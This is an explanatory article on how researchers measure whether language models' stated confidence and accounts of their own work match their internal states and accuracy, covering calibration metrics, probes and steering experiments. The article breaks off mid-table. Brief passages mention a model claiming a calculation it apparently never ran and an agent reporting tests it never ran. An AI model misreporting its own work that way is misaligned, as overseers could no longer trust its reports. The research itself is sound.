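# AI models' reports of their own confidence and ability as evidence of reliability and alignment

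## What a model's self-report is and what it can be checked against

In AI research, a self-report is a statement a model makes about itself, such as how sure it is of an answer, whether it can do a task, or what it did during one. The models are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and answer questions about themselves as fluently as questions about geography. Researchers study self-reports partly for reliability, since a user who cannot check a claim wants to know how far to trust it, and partly for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, call a model honest if it can express everything it represents internally in natural language without misrepresenting it. If such a model had a malign internal state, people could learn of it by asking.

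Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year a minor composer died and how sure it is, and it answers "1874, about 90% sure". That percentage is a stated confidence. If a programmer asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, whether it can fix a certain bug, the estimate of success it gives before starting is advance confidence. If the agent later writes that it fixed the bug, ran the tests and saw them all pass, that is an account of work done. Evidence outside each statement could show it to be wrong: the composer's death certificate for the first, the outcome of the attempt for the second, and the log of commands for the third. The 90% can also be compared with what was happening inside the model when it produced the answer, though that is harder to observe.

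### A report is generated text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers called activations and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new activations from the previous ones. It then uses the final activations to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training first teaches the model to predict text that people wrote. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant.

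The "90%" comes out of this same loop. The model produces "90" because that token was probable after that question and that answer, not because it has a built-in measure of confidence to copy from. The activations may well carry information about how reliable the answer is, and training may have tied the number to that information. Or the number may reflect how people usually talk when they answer such questions. The model generates the number the same way in both cases. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) adds that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell its own earlier tokens from text that someone else supplied, so a question about "your answer" is in practice a question about a passage in the model's input.

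*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a case where a model's explanation of its computation didn't match the computation itself. Researchers at the company traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path computed the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition without that guidance.

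They also report a case closer to the agent's account of its work. When asked to compute the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. This is the weaker of the two findings, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, so it may have missed the calculation. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, they did find the intermediate step the model had written down.

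A model's report can be a readout of its internal state, but it need not be, and how often it is remains unsettled. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reviews mixed results. In one, models computed a confidence signal while answering, stored it near the answer and retrieved it when asked for their confidence. In another, the direction in the activations that tracked correctness was perpendicular to the one that tracked stated confidence.

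### Four sources of a confidence figure

A model asked how confident it is may reply with a percentage, a label such as "fairly confident" or a hedge such as "I think". In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that models giving percentages favour multiples of five, and that their stated confidence on questions with four options sometimes fell below 25%. This is incoherent if the model picks the option it considers most likely, because the likeliest of four options must have a probability of at least 25%. Hedges must first be translated into numbers, which Terranova and colleagues did by asking crowdworkers what range of confidence each phrase conveyed to them.

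The other three sources give internal confidence, which does not depend on what the model writes about itself. Token probabilities are the most direct. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher reads the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D just before it answers, rescales them to add up to one and takes the largest. Free text is harder, because a model certain of its claim may still split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A researcher can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "True", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). This method also involves asking the model a question, but the researcher uses the probability of "True" rather than the model's written reply.

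A researcher can measure agreement across repeated samples using only the model's text. The researcher asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculates the share of replies that give the most common answer. If the replies are free text, a second model usually groups them by meaning first. Ten samples measure agreement only in steps of ten percentage points, and each additional sample adds to the cost.

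A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), before a model generated any tokens, probes separated the questions it could answer from those it could not, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The test left out questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which are presumably harder to classify. A probe's result also depends on what it was trained to predict. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained theirs to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another, not whether the answers were right.

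The sources also differ in the access they require and in cost, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out in a survey of the field:

| Source | What the researcher reads | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | A number or hedge in the reply | Text only | One run |
| Token probabilities | The probability of the answer, or of "True" | Output probabilities | One run |
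| Repeated samples | The share of replies that agree | Text only | One run per sample |
| Probe | A classifier's output | Activations | About one run, once trained |

The choice of method often depends on how much access the user has to the model. As *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out, people who use a commercial model through its ordinary programming interface can often only ask the model for its confidence or sample several answers. Stated confidence would therefore attract attention even if it were the worst of the four methods.

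### Correctness, internal state and behaviour

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is calibrated, then 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, are right. Terranova and colleagues compared the calibration of different sources of confidence estimates in 23 variants of open models, using a thousand multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities did best overall, followed by repeated samples, hedges, and stated percentages. When they removed the answer options and let some of the models write freely, hedges did slightly better than token probabilities, but both did badly.

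A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping a user tell which answers to trust. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right and attaches "60%" to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but a user looking at any one answer learns only the model's average accuracy. The model's confidence figures lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this example to argue that calibration alone is the wrong target. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, where stated confidence, once recalibrated, clustered near the models' average accuracy. By the usual measure, it looked better calibrated than agreement across samples, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only about half as well.

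A report is faithful if it matches the model's own internal state or behaviour, whether or not the model is right about the world. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) applies this test to each assertion separately. Suppose a reply states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". The reply is faithful if the model's internal confidence is high for the first claim and correspondingly lower for the second. For Yona and colleagues, "I am confident" should indicate that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one.

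Suppose a model has absorbed a common error and names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Asked a hundred times, it answers Sydney every time and says it is 95% sure. The report is faithful because the model's answer is so stable, but the answer is wrong every time. If the model does the same on a whole set of such questions, its calibration on that set is very poor, because it reports 95% confidence and gets no answers right. Yona and colleagues classify these errors as honest mistakes, which only more knowledge will fix.

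The model that always reports 60% confidence has the opposite problem. Its samples will all agree on some questions and vary widely on others, but its report never changes, so it misdescribes the model's state in both cases. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer cares mostly about correctness, but someone checking whether a model conceals things needs to know whether its reports are faithful, which a good calibration score doesn't establish.

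A model's stated confidence can be checked against its behaviour, without access to its internals. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In a separate prompt, they let the same models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. Of 15,000 replies, 13,121 gave a confidence of 90 or more, yet the model passed in 26.8% of those cases. The models were right only 28% of the time on the questions where the researchers could compare all their measures, so passing was often sensible and the stated confidence looks wrong. Larger current models may do better, but anyone can run the same test on them.

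Evaluators can check a model's advance confidence against its attempt at the task, and its account of completed work against the log. If an agent reports passing tests it never ran, the log is enough to show that the report is unfaithful, without a probe of the model's internals. None of these comparisons establishes grounding, the stronger property that the state described caused the report.

### The 2022 experiments and the four positions

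Robert Long's 2026 reading list on AI self-knowledge, *Internal experience machines*, places two papers from 2022 among the earliest work on the subject. In the first to appear, Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" or "Medium" after its answers to arithmetic questions. The training labels were GPT-3's own accuracy on each type of question, so if it got 30% of one type right, every question of that type was labelled 30%. On unfamiliar questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208?", the stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0, against 37.4 for the token probability of the answer and 34.1 for a fixed guess. On multiplication and division, its error was 15.5, no better than the fixed guess at 15.3 and worse than token probabilities at 10.4.

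Lin and colleagues showed that a model could learn to express useful uncertainty in words. They did not show that the words described the model's state on a particular question, because the confidence labels were assigned to types of question, not to individual questions. They also noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without having that person's beliefs, though they thought this unlikely for a model that stayed calibrated across diverse questions.

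Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. Besides P(True), which judges an existing answer, they introduced P(IK), for "I know", which estimates before the model answers whether it will be right. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model, through an added output, to predict the fraction that were correct. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) separated the trivia questions the model could answer from those it could not with a score of 0.86, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. On a story-completion task the score dropped to 0.61, and calibration on new tasks was often poor.

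"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also describes training the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage, an approach dropped after early experiments brought no major gains. Its best-known evidence that models "know what they know" is therefore closer to a probe than to a self-report. The paper also left open whether the model had learned what it could answer or just which questions are hard for anyone. A comparison of two models with different training data somewhat favoured the first explanation.

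There are four main views on what to do with self-reports. Some people consider a report useful to the extent that it predicts errors, and think its origin hardly matters. Others would bypass the report and read the model's internals, which they argue often carry information about reliability that the report omits. A third group, including Yona and colleagues, would train models until what they state matches their internal confidence. Sceptics argue that a self-report is generated text like any other, and that nobody should treat it as self-knowledge without independent evidence of the state it describes.

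## How agreement between reports and internal states is estimated

Researchers estimate how closely a model's stated confidence follows its internal confidence by asking the model a set of questions, recording both figures for each answer and comparing them across the set. If the questions have known answers, researchers can also record which of the model's answers were correct. The result depends considerably on which internal measure and statistic they choose, and the same reports can score very well on one statistic and very poorly on another.

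### Collecting the figures

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to work with. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, used them for most of their comparison of 30 open models. They prompted each model to choose an option and rate its confidence in that choice from 0 to 10, then divided the rating by ten. For internal confidence, they used the token probability of the chosen option.

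A model's stated confidence and its token probability have to refer to the same answer, but they may not if they come from separate prompts. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) describes a test in African languages where the two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of questions. The researchers therefore scored each prompt's confidence on that prompt's own answers. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probability, and its error was also higher on the questions where both prompts gave the same answer. In English the two errors were about equal.

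Asking for a rating could also change the token probabilities that the researcher wants to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues checked this by rerunning every task without the request. Accuracy did not change, and token probabilities did not change measurably in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions. In base models, which have only learned to predict text, the average token probability fell slightly, from 0.62 without the request to 0.57 or 0.60 with it, depending on the prompt.

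For free text, many researchers use semantic entropy. They start from sampled replies that a second model has grouped by meaning, and add up the probability of the replies in each group. If p(c) is the share of probability that falls to group c, the entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

Suppose four of five replies mean "Washington" and one means "Adams", and each group's probability is its share of the replies. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all five agreed, even on a wrong answer, and 1.61 if all five differed in meaning. Zhang and colleagues sample five replies and use a simpler estimate, the average of −log p(c) over the groups. High entropy means low confidence under either method, so they reverse its sign before comparing it with a rating. The result depends on the number of replies and on how well the second model judges whether replies mean the same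 thing.

### Comparing reports with the internal measure

Take four answers with stated confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and token probabilities of 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Write s for the stated figures, p for the token probabilities, and s̄ and p̄ for their averages. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs fit a straight line:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² ]

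Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Here it is exactly 1, because every drop of 0.05 in stated confidence goes with a drop of 0.10 in token probability. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values. It is also 1 here, and would stay at 1 if the relation were curved, as long as both measures put the answers in the same order.

Both correlations ignore the size of the numbers. The stated figures in the example are far higher than the token probabilities, which the mean gap picks up:

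mean gap = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − pᵢ| = (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.325

The mean gap has the opposite weakness. If a model's token probabilities stay near 0.9 and it reports 90% every time, the gap is small, but the reports don't indicate which answers the model is less sure of.

Yona and colleagues use a version of the gap for free text. For each assertion in a reply, a judge model estimates how likely a reader would think it true from the wording alone, which they call decisiveness. Internal confidence is the share of repeated samples that do not contradict the assertion. The faithfulness of the reply is then

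faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

A model that is usually confident could score well on agreement between its wording and its internal confidence by always sounding confident. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues group assertions by level of internal confidence and give each group equal weight. On the adjusted score, 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. They report scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current models.

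### Comparing reports with the right answers

None of these statistics uses the third list. Calibration does, but as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), no finite test can check it at every possible level of confidence. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and weights the bin by its share of the answers:

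ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose that only the first two of the four answers are right. Average stated confidence is 0.875 and accuracy is 0.5, so the model is overconfident by 0.375. Its calibration error depends on the number of bins. The error is 0.375 with two equal-width bins between 0 and 1, 0.40 with ten and 0.45 with twenty. With twenty bins, each answer has its own bin. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, even a well-judged confidence of 70% would count as an error of at least 0.3.

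This is less of a problem in a test with thousands of answers, but the choice of bins still matters. *Calibrate* (2022) shows that the number and placement of bins can drastically change how well calibrated a model looks. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), bins that adapt to the data give steadier results than bins of equal width. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses the name "estimated calibration error" because the figure is always an estimate from a sample. The model from the previous section that attaches "60%" to every answer would have an error of zero.

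The Brier score needs no bins. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the average squared error:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The stated figures in the example score 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always reporting 50%. The token probabilities score 0.17. Better calibration and better discrimination both improve the score, so a researcher cannot tell from a poor score alone which is lacking. The score also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.09, while one that is right half the time and always reports 50% scores 0.25, though neither model's reports distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

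For discrimination alone, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the scale from 0.5 to 1 on which the previous section gave its probe results. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. To compute it, a researcher pairs every right answer with every wrong answer and counts the wins W, where the right answer has the higher confidence, and the ties T:

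AUROC = (W + T/2) / (number of right answers × number of wrong answers)

The example has two right and two wrong answers, which make four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher reported confidence in all four, so the AUROC is 1. Although the reported confidences are much too high, someone who knew how this model behaves could accept both right answers and neither wrong one by using a threshold of 0.90.

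If every stated value becomes 0.95, all four pairs tie and the AUROC falls to 0.5. Correlation becomes undefined, because no stated value differs from the average and the formula divides zero by zero. The other statistics merely get somewhat worse:

| Statistic | Stated 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | Stated 0.95 four times |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson or Spearman correlation with token probability | 1 | Undefined |
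| Mean gap to token probability | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| Calibration error, ten bins | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |

A model with a respectable AUROC can still have to withhold many correct answers to become reliable. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28% of them. Most published AUROCs for factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85.

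### Thirty models on ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues computed several of these statistics on the same data. They used base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of the tasks are multiple choice, with at most 200 questions each, and include judging grammar, spotting paraphrases, reasoning about cause and effect, and general knowledge. The other two tasks, trivia and questions about a passage, require free-text answers.

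Stated confidence and token probability were each averaged over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt. Across all combinations, the two averages had a moderate correlation of 0.48, but the correlation was only 0.26 among base models and practically zero among instruction-tuned ones. Instruction-tuned models tend to have higher values on both measures, and this difference between the groups probably accounts for much of the overall correlation.

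Across the questions within a combination, the correlation averaged 0.135, which means one figure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Averages can agree much better than this, because averaging cancels the noise from question to question and leaves the differences between tasks and between models. But a user deciding whether to trust one answer needs to know how well the figures agree on single questions. The 0.135 may also be slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues chose the sample ratings in their prompts partly for the correlation they produced in trials on three tasks and three models.

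Whether instruction-tuned models do better than base models depends on the statistic. The instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation, 0.172 against 0.118, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their stated confidence was further from their token probability, at 0.271 against 0.241 on a distance measure similar to the mean gap. The clearest difference was in calibration error, which was higher for the instruction-tuned models, at 0.287 against 0.191. A researcher who reported only the correlation could conclude that instruction tuning helps, but the calibration error clearly suggests that it hurts. The calibration result may not generalize, since Terranova and colleagues found in their multilingual test that instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence.

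Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the two measures agree better on easier tasks, but their evidence is weak. They adjusted accuracy for guessing, so that 0 means chance and 1 means all correct whatever the number of options, and fitted a line relating agreement to adjusted accuracy across the eight tasks. The slope was positive, but its confidence interval ran from −0.84 to 1.56, so the data are compatible with no effect or a reverse one. The slope was significant only when they left out one task, which asks for the funniest misspelling of a band or film name. When they fitted a separate line for each combination of model and prompt, 30 of the 45 lines sloped upwards, but the average slope was close to zero.

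The effect of wording is better established. In a test on three models, Zhang and colleagues put a short remark before the task. Without a remark, the average rating was 8.43 out of 10 and its correlation with token probability was 0.27. Praise such as "You are a genius" raised the average rating to 8.81 and lowered the correlation to 0.13. Harsh criticism raised the rating to 8.61, and irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised it to 8.65. Both also lowered the correlation. When the researchers told the models to make the rating reflect their final-layer probabilities, neither the ratings nor the correlation changed significantly. The experiment does not show whether the models ignored that instruction or were unable to follow it.

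On the free-text tasks, the researchers compared the average rating over five replies with semantic entropy. Correlations for trivia ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 in instruction-tuned models and from −0.03 to 0.36 in base models. Correlations for questions about a passage ranged from −0.15 to 0.25. Trivia answers are short and easy to group by meaning, which may explain part of the difference.

All of these models are open and fairly small by the standards of 2026, because the method requires access to token probabilities. The correlations may be higher or lower in the largest commercial models.

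### Why a narrow range lowers correlation

Zhang and colleagues found that the distribution of the scores explained more of these patterns than model family or version did. Instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities close to 1 and ratings close to the top of the scale. When both figures vary little, their correlation tends to fall even if the link between them has not weakened.

A narrow band does no harm by itself. The stated figures in the four-answer example span only 0.15 and correlate perfectly with token probability. The trouble comes from noise and rounding. Suppose a model's rating equals its internal confidence plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If internal confidence has a standard deviation of 0.20 across the questions, the correlation is

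0.20 / √(0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.89

If the questions are more alike and the standard deviation of internal confidence is only 0.05, the same calculation gives 0.45, even though the model turns internal confidence into ratings in the same way in both cases. Rounding lowers the estimate further, because a model that only answers 9 or 10 gives the same rating to many answers with different token probabilities.

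Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter base model's ratings shrank from 1.23 to 0.71 points out of 10, and the average correlation for the Qwen models fell from 0.34 to 0.22. The near-zero correlation among the averages of instruction-tuned models may likewise reflect too little variation for a connection to show, so it is weak evidence that their ratings are unconnected to their token probabilities.

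In regressions by Zhang and colleagues, a wider spread of ratings went with a higher correlation but also with a larger gap between rating and token probability, so the results don't show that developers should simply get models to spread their ratings out. More varied ratings can still be useful for ranking. In a small trial, the researchers sampled 16 replies per question from GPT-4.1 nano and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with unweighted votes, 75.3% with votes weighted by one of three confidence labels, and 78.3% with votes weighted by a rating from 0 to 10. The trial covered one model on eight tasks, and each method used a different prompt, which may account for some of the gain.

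### Token probability is only a proxy

A low correlation can also occur because token probability is a poor measure of the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues say they do not treat it as the true value. In their instruction-tuned models, calibration error was 0.286 for token probabilities and 0.287 for stated confidence. In base models, the error for token probabilities was 0.13 to 0.14. If an instruction-tuned model's ratings matched its token probabilities exactly, they would be perfectly faithful by this test but hardly any better calibrated than its current ratings.

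A model's stated confidence could also draw on something in the model other than the probability of the answer's tokens. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, using trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities alone would have missed most of the variation that the activations explained.

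Average token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75 and stated confidence with 0.71, so neither was clearly better. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from how easily it produced the words. If they are right, stated confidence should correlate only modestly with token probability, even when the model reports its evaluation faithfully. Probes may measure that evaluation more closely, but they have their own problems.

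### Testing for a causal link

Even a high correlation would not show why the two figures move together. Suppose some questions are more obscure than others. On an obscure question, a model trained on few relevant texts divides its probability among several answers. It may also give a low rating because it has learned from human writing that people hedge about obscure matters. The two figures would then fall together even if the model's rating did not depend on its internal confidence.

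The misspelling task may be a real example of this. Accuracy was fairly low but the correlation was high, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that confidence depended on how familiar a spelling looked. Researchers can compare questions of similar difficulty, but they can't control for cues that nobody has thought of.

Steering can test whether a model's rating of itself depends on its activations, which correlation alone cannot establish. The researcher leaves the text, and so every cue in it, unchanged and adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs. If the rating then moves as predicted, it depends on the activations along that direction. Any large disturbance might change a rating, though, so the test also needs random directions of the same size for comparison. It also matters where the researcher applies the change, because a rating is supposed to describe the model's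 state before the question, and a change made during the answer bypasses that state.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, ran such a test on ratings of mood-like states rather than confidence. They had eight instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each hold 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After every turn, they used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. They calculated each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

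To get a direction for happiness, the researchers had the model answer neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad. They then took the difference between the average activations, scaled by how much the activations varied. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. Steering along these directions changed the models' ordinary replies as intended, and a judge model picked out the reply that showed more of the target state 63% to 97% of the time.

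Without steering, the ratings were only weakly related to the states they were supposed to describe. Martorell and Bianchi read each probe over the model's last response before the question, and again at the start of its answer. A rise of one standard deviation in the earlier reading went with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. The same rise in the later reading went with a rise of 0.09 to 0.33. The question itself typically moved the probe readings by 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response moved them by just as much.

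When the researchers steered the models during the conversation, the question and the answer, the models' self-ratings moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in the opposite direction in two. The average change between steering a state down and steering it up was 2.1 points for happiness and 0.9 to 1.0 points for the other states. On its own, this suggests that the models draw on these states when they rate themselves.

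The controls weaken that interpretation. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi also steered along 20 random directions for each state. The intended direction moved the rating more than any of the 20 in only four of the eight combinations of model and state. In the smallest model, some random directions moved ratings by almost 4 points on the ten-point scale. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they also varied where they applied the steering. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. Steering only before the question shifted the probe readings for the last response by 9 to 16 standard deviations but hardly changed the rating, except for focus, where it produced 29% of the full effect.

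The ratings were also not very specific to their own probes. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and chance alone would produce about 8. A finer test, which shuffled the probes, did find a slightly stronger association with the matching probe. The models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of the user, nearly as much as with their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. This would be expected if the tone of the conversation drove much of the variation in all three.

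Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that a probe read at the start of the answer may partly detect the number the model is about to write. A direction that only made high digits more likely would also pass the steering test. Reversing the scale, so that 0 meant happiest, would help to distinguish such a direction from one that represents the model's state. They used a single wording and compressed versions of the models, and did not let the models reason before answering, so other set-ups might give better results. Ratings were not more closely tied to the state before the question in larger models, across sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

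Stated confidence has done better in the same kind of test. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma at the line break after its answer, which the model processes before the request for a rating. Stated confidence rose or fell as intended, while steering at the next token had no effect. They then copied the activations at the line break from an answer the model had rated low into the processing of one it had rated high. The rating dropped, although the question and answer text had not changed, and copying from another high-rated answer had much less effect. This is evidence that the ratings are at least partly grounded in internal states, whether or not models introspect. However, the signal behind a rating can be inaccurate. In this model, a wrong answer still received higher confidence than a right one in more than a quarter of comparisons, counting ties as half.

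## The case that a report is useful if it predicts errors

People trust a thermometer because its readings have matched the temperature in the past, though few could explain why the liquid rises. Defenders of the first position treat self-reports the same way. If answers marked "90% sure" turn out right far more often than answers marked "60% sure", the figures are useful, whether the model based them on its internal state, the topic of the question or the way people talk. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a stated score as one noisy observation, not as a calibrated truth. On this view, the weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability on single questions matters little, because users want to predict errors, not token probabilities.

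A model's stated confidence can be off in a consistent way, or it can stay the same whether or not the model is right. The argument that stated confidence is useful because it predicts errors is much stronger in the first case. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is still useful because its owner can subtract five, but one stuck at 20 degrees is useless, even in a room that happens to be at 20.

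### Practical reasons for asking

Most users and many outside evaluators cannot see a model's internals, so often their main option is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests using this estimate to decide when to send a hard query to a stronger model or a doubtful answer to a human reviewer.

People can read a model's report without special tools, and the report can cover matters for which nobody has built a probe. Someone who receives a summary of a long contract can ask which clause the model is least sure it understood. To answer that with a probe, a researcher would probably first have to collect many summaries with known misreadings. The model's reply may still be worthless, and a consistent defender of this position would want to see how well such replies have predicted errors before relying on them.

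Asking a model for its confidence takes little compute, but running a probe can take even less. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a trained probe used less compute than generating a single token, while a model has to write out its stated confidence. However, when Yang and colleagues used confidence to divide a fixed number of attempts among maths problems, the stated confidence of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, worked about as well as a probe.

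### The record of recent models

The early evidence was mixed. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, according to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Xiong and colleagues, in work from 2023 and 2024, found that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve as models became more capable. Both results concern models that are now several generations old.

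ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 newer models, the latest from early 2026, on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions covered physical scenes, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newest models in the test.

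Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.143, so the confidence figures it actually gave helped separate right answers from wrong ones. However, the mix of questions made this fairly easy. A model can improve its score a lot by giving high figures for calculations and 25% for kiosk questions, even if it can't tell a correct calculation from an incorrect one.

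### Recalibration

Users can correct a model's stated confidence through recalibration, which replaces each figure with an estimate of how often answers with that figure have been right in the past. One common method, isotonic regression, also requires that a higher stated figure never get a lower corrected one.

Suppose a developer has 500 answers that someone has already checked, and the model gave only four different figures:

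| Stated | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The developer calculates the accuracy at each stated confidence level and looks for places where accuracy falls as confidence rises. Here it falls from 0.64 at 0.80 to 0.60 at 0.90, so the method merges the answers at those two levels. Of these 200 answers, 124 are right, so both levels get a corrected confidence of 0.62. If that were lower than the figure for the level before them, the method would merge again, and it stops when no falls remain. Of all corrections that never reverse the order of the confidence levels, this one has the smallest squared error on the 500 answers.

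The model's average stated confidence was 0.86 and its accuracy was 0.63. The correction closes that gap completely on these data, but this proves little because the developer built the correction from the same answers, and a fair test needs new ones. The correction also leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, apart from the new tie, so it can barely improve discrimination.

### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

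In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried isotonic recalibration on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and large models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The study is mainly about abstention, a model's choice not to answer, and is separate from the work on Gemma's ratings in the previous section.

The researchers turned difficult factual questions into multiple choice, using 1,000 for calibration and another 1,000 for the experiment. In the first phase, each model had to pick one of four answers. In a separate prompt, the researchers then showed it the question and its answer and asked it to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the third, the researchers steered Gemma's activations towards higher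 or lower confidence. In the fourth, they told the models to abstain below a confidence threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

Recalibration reduced the calibration error of the labels from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.032 or less:

| Model | Error as stated | Error after recalibration | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
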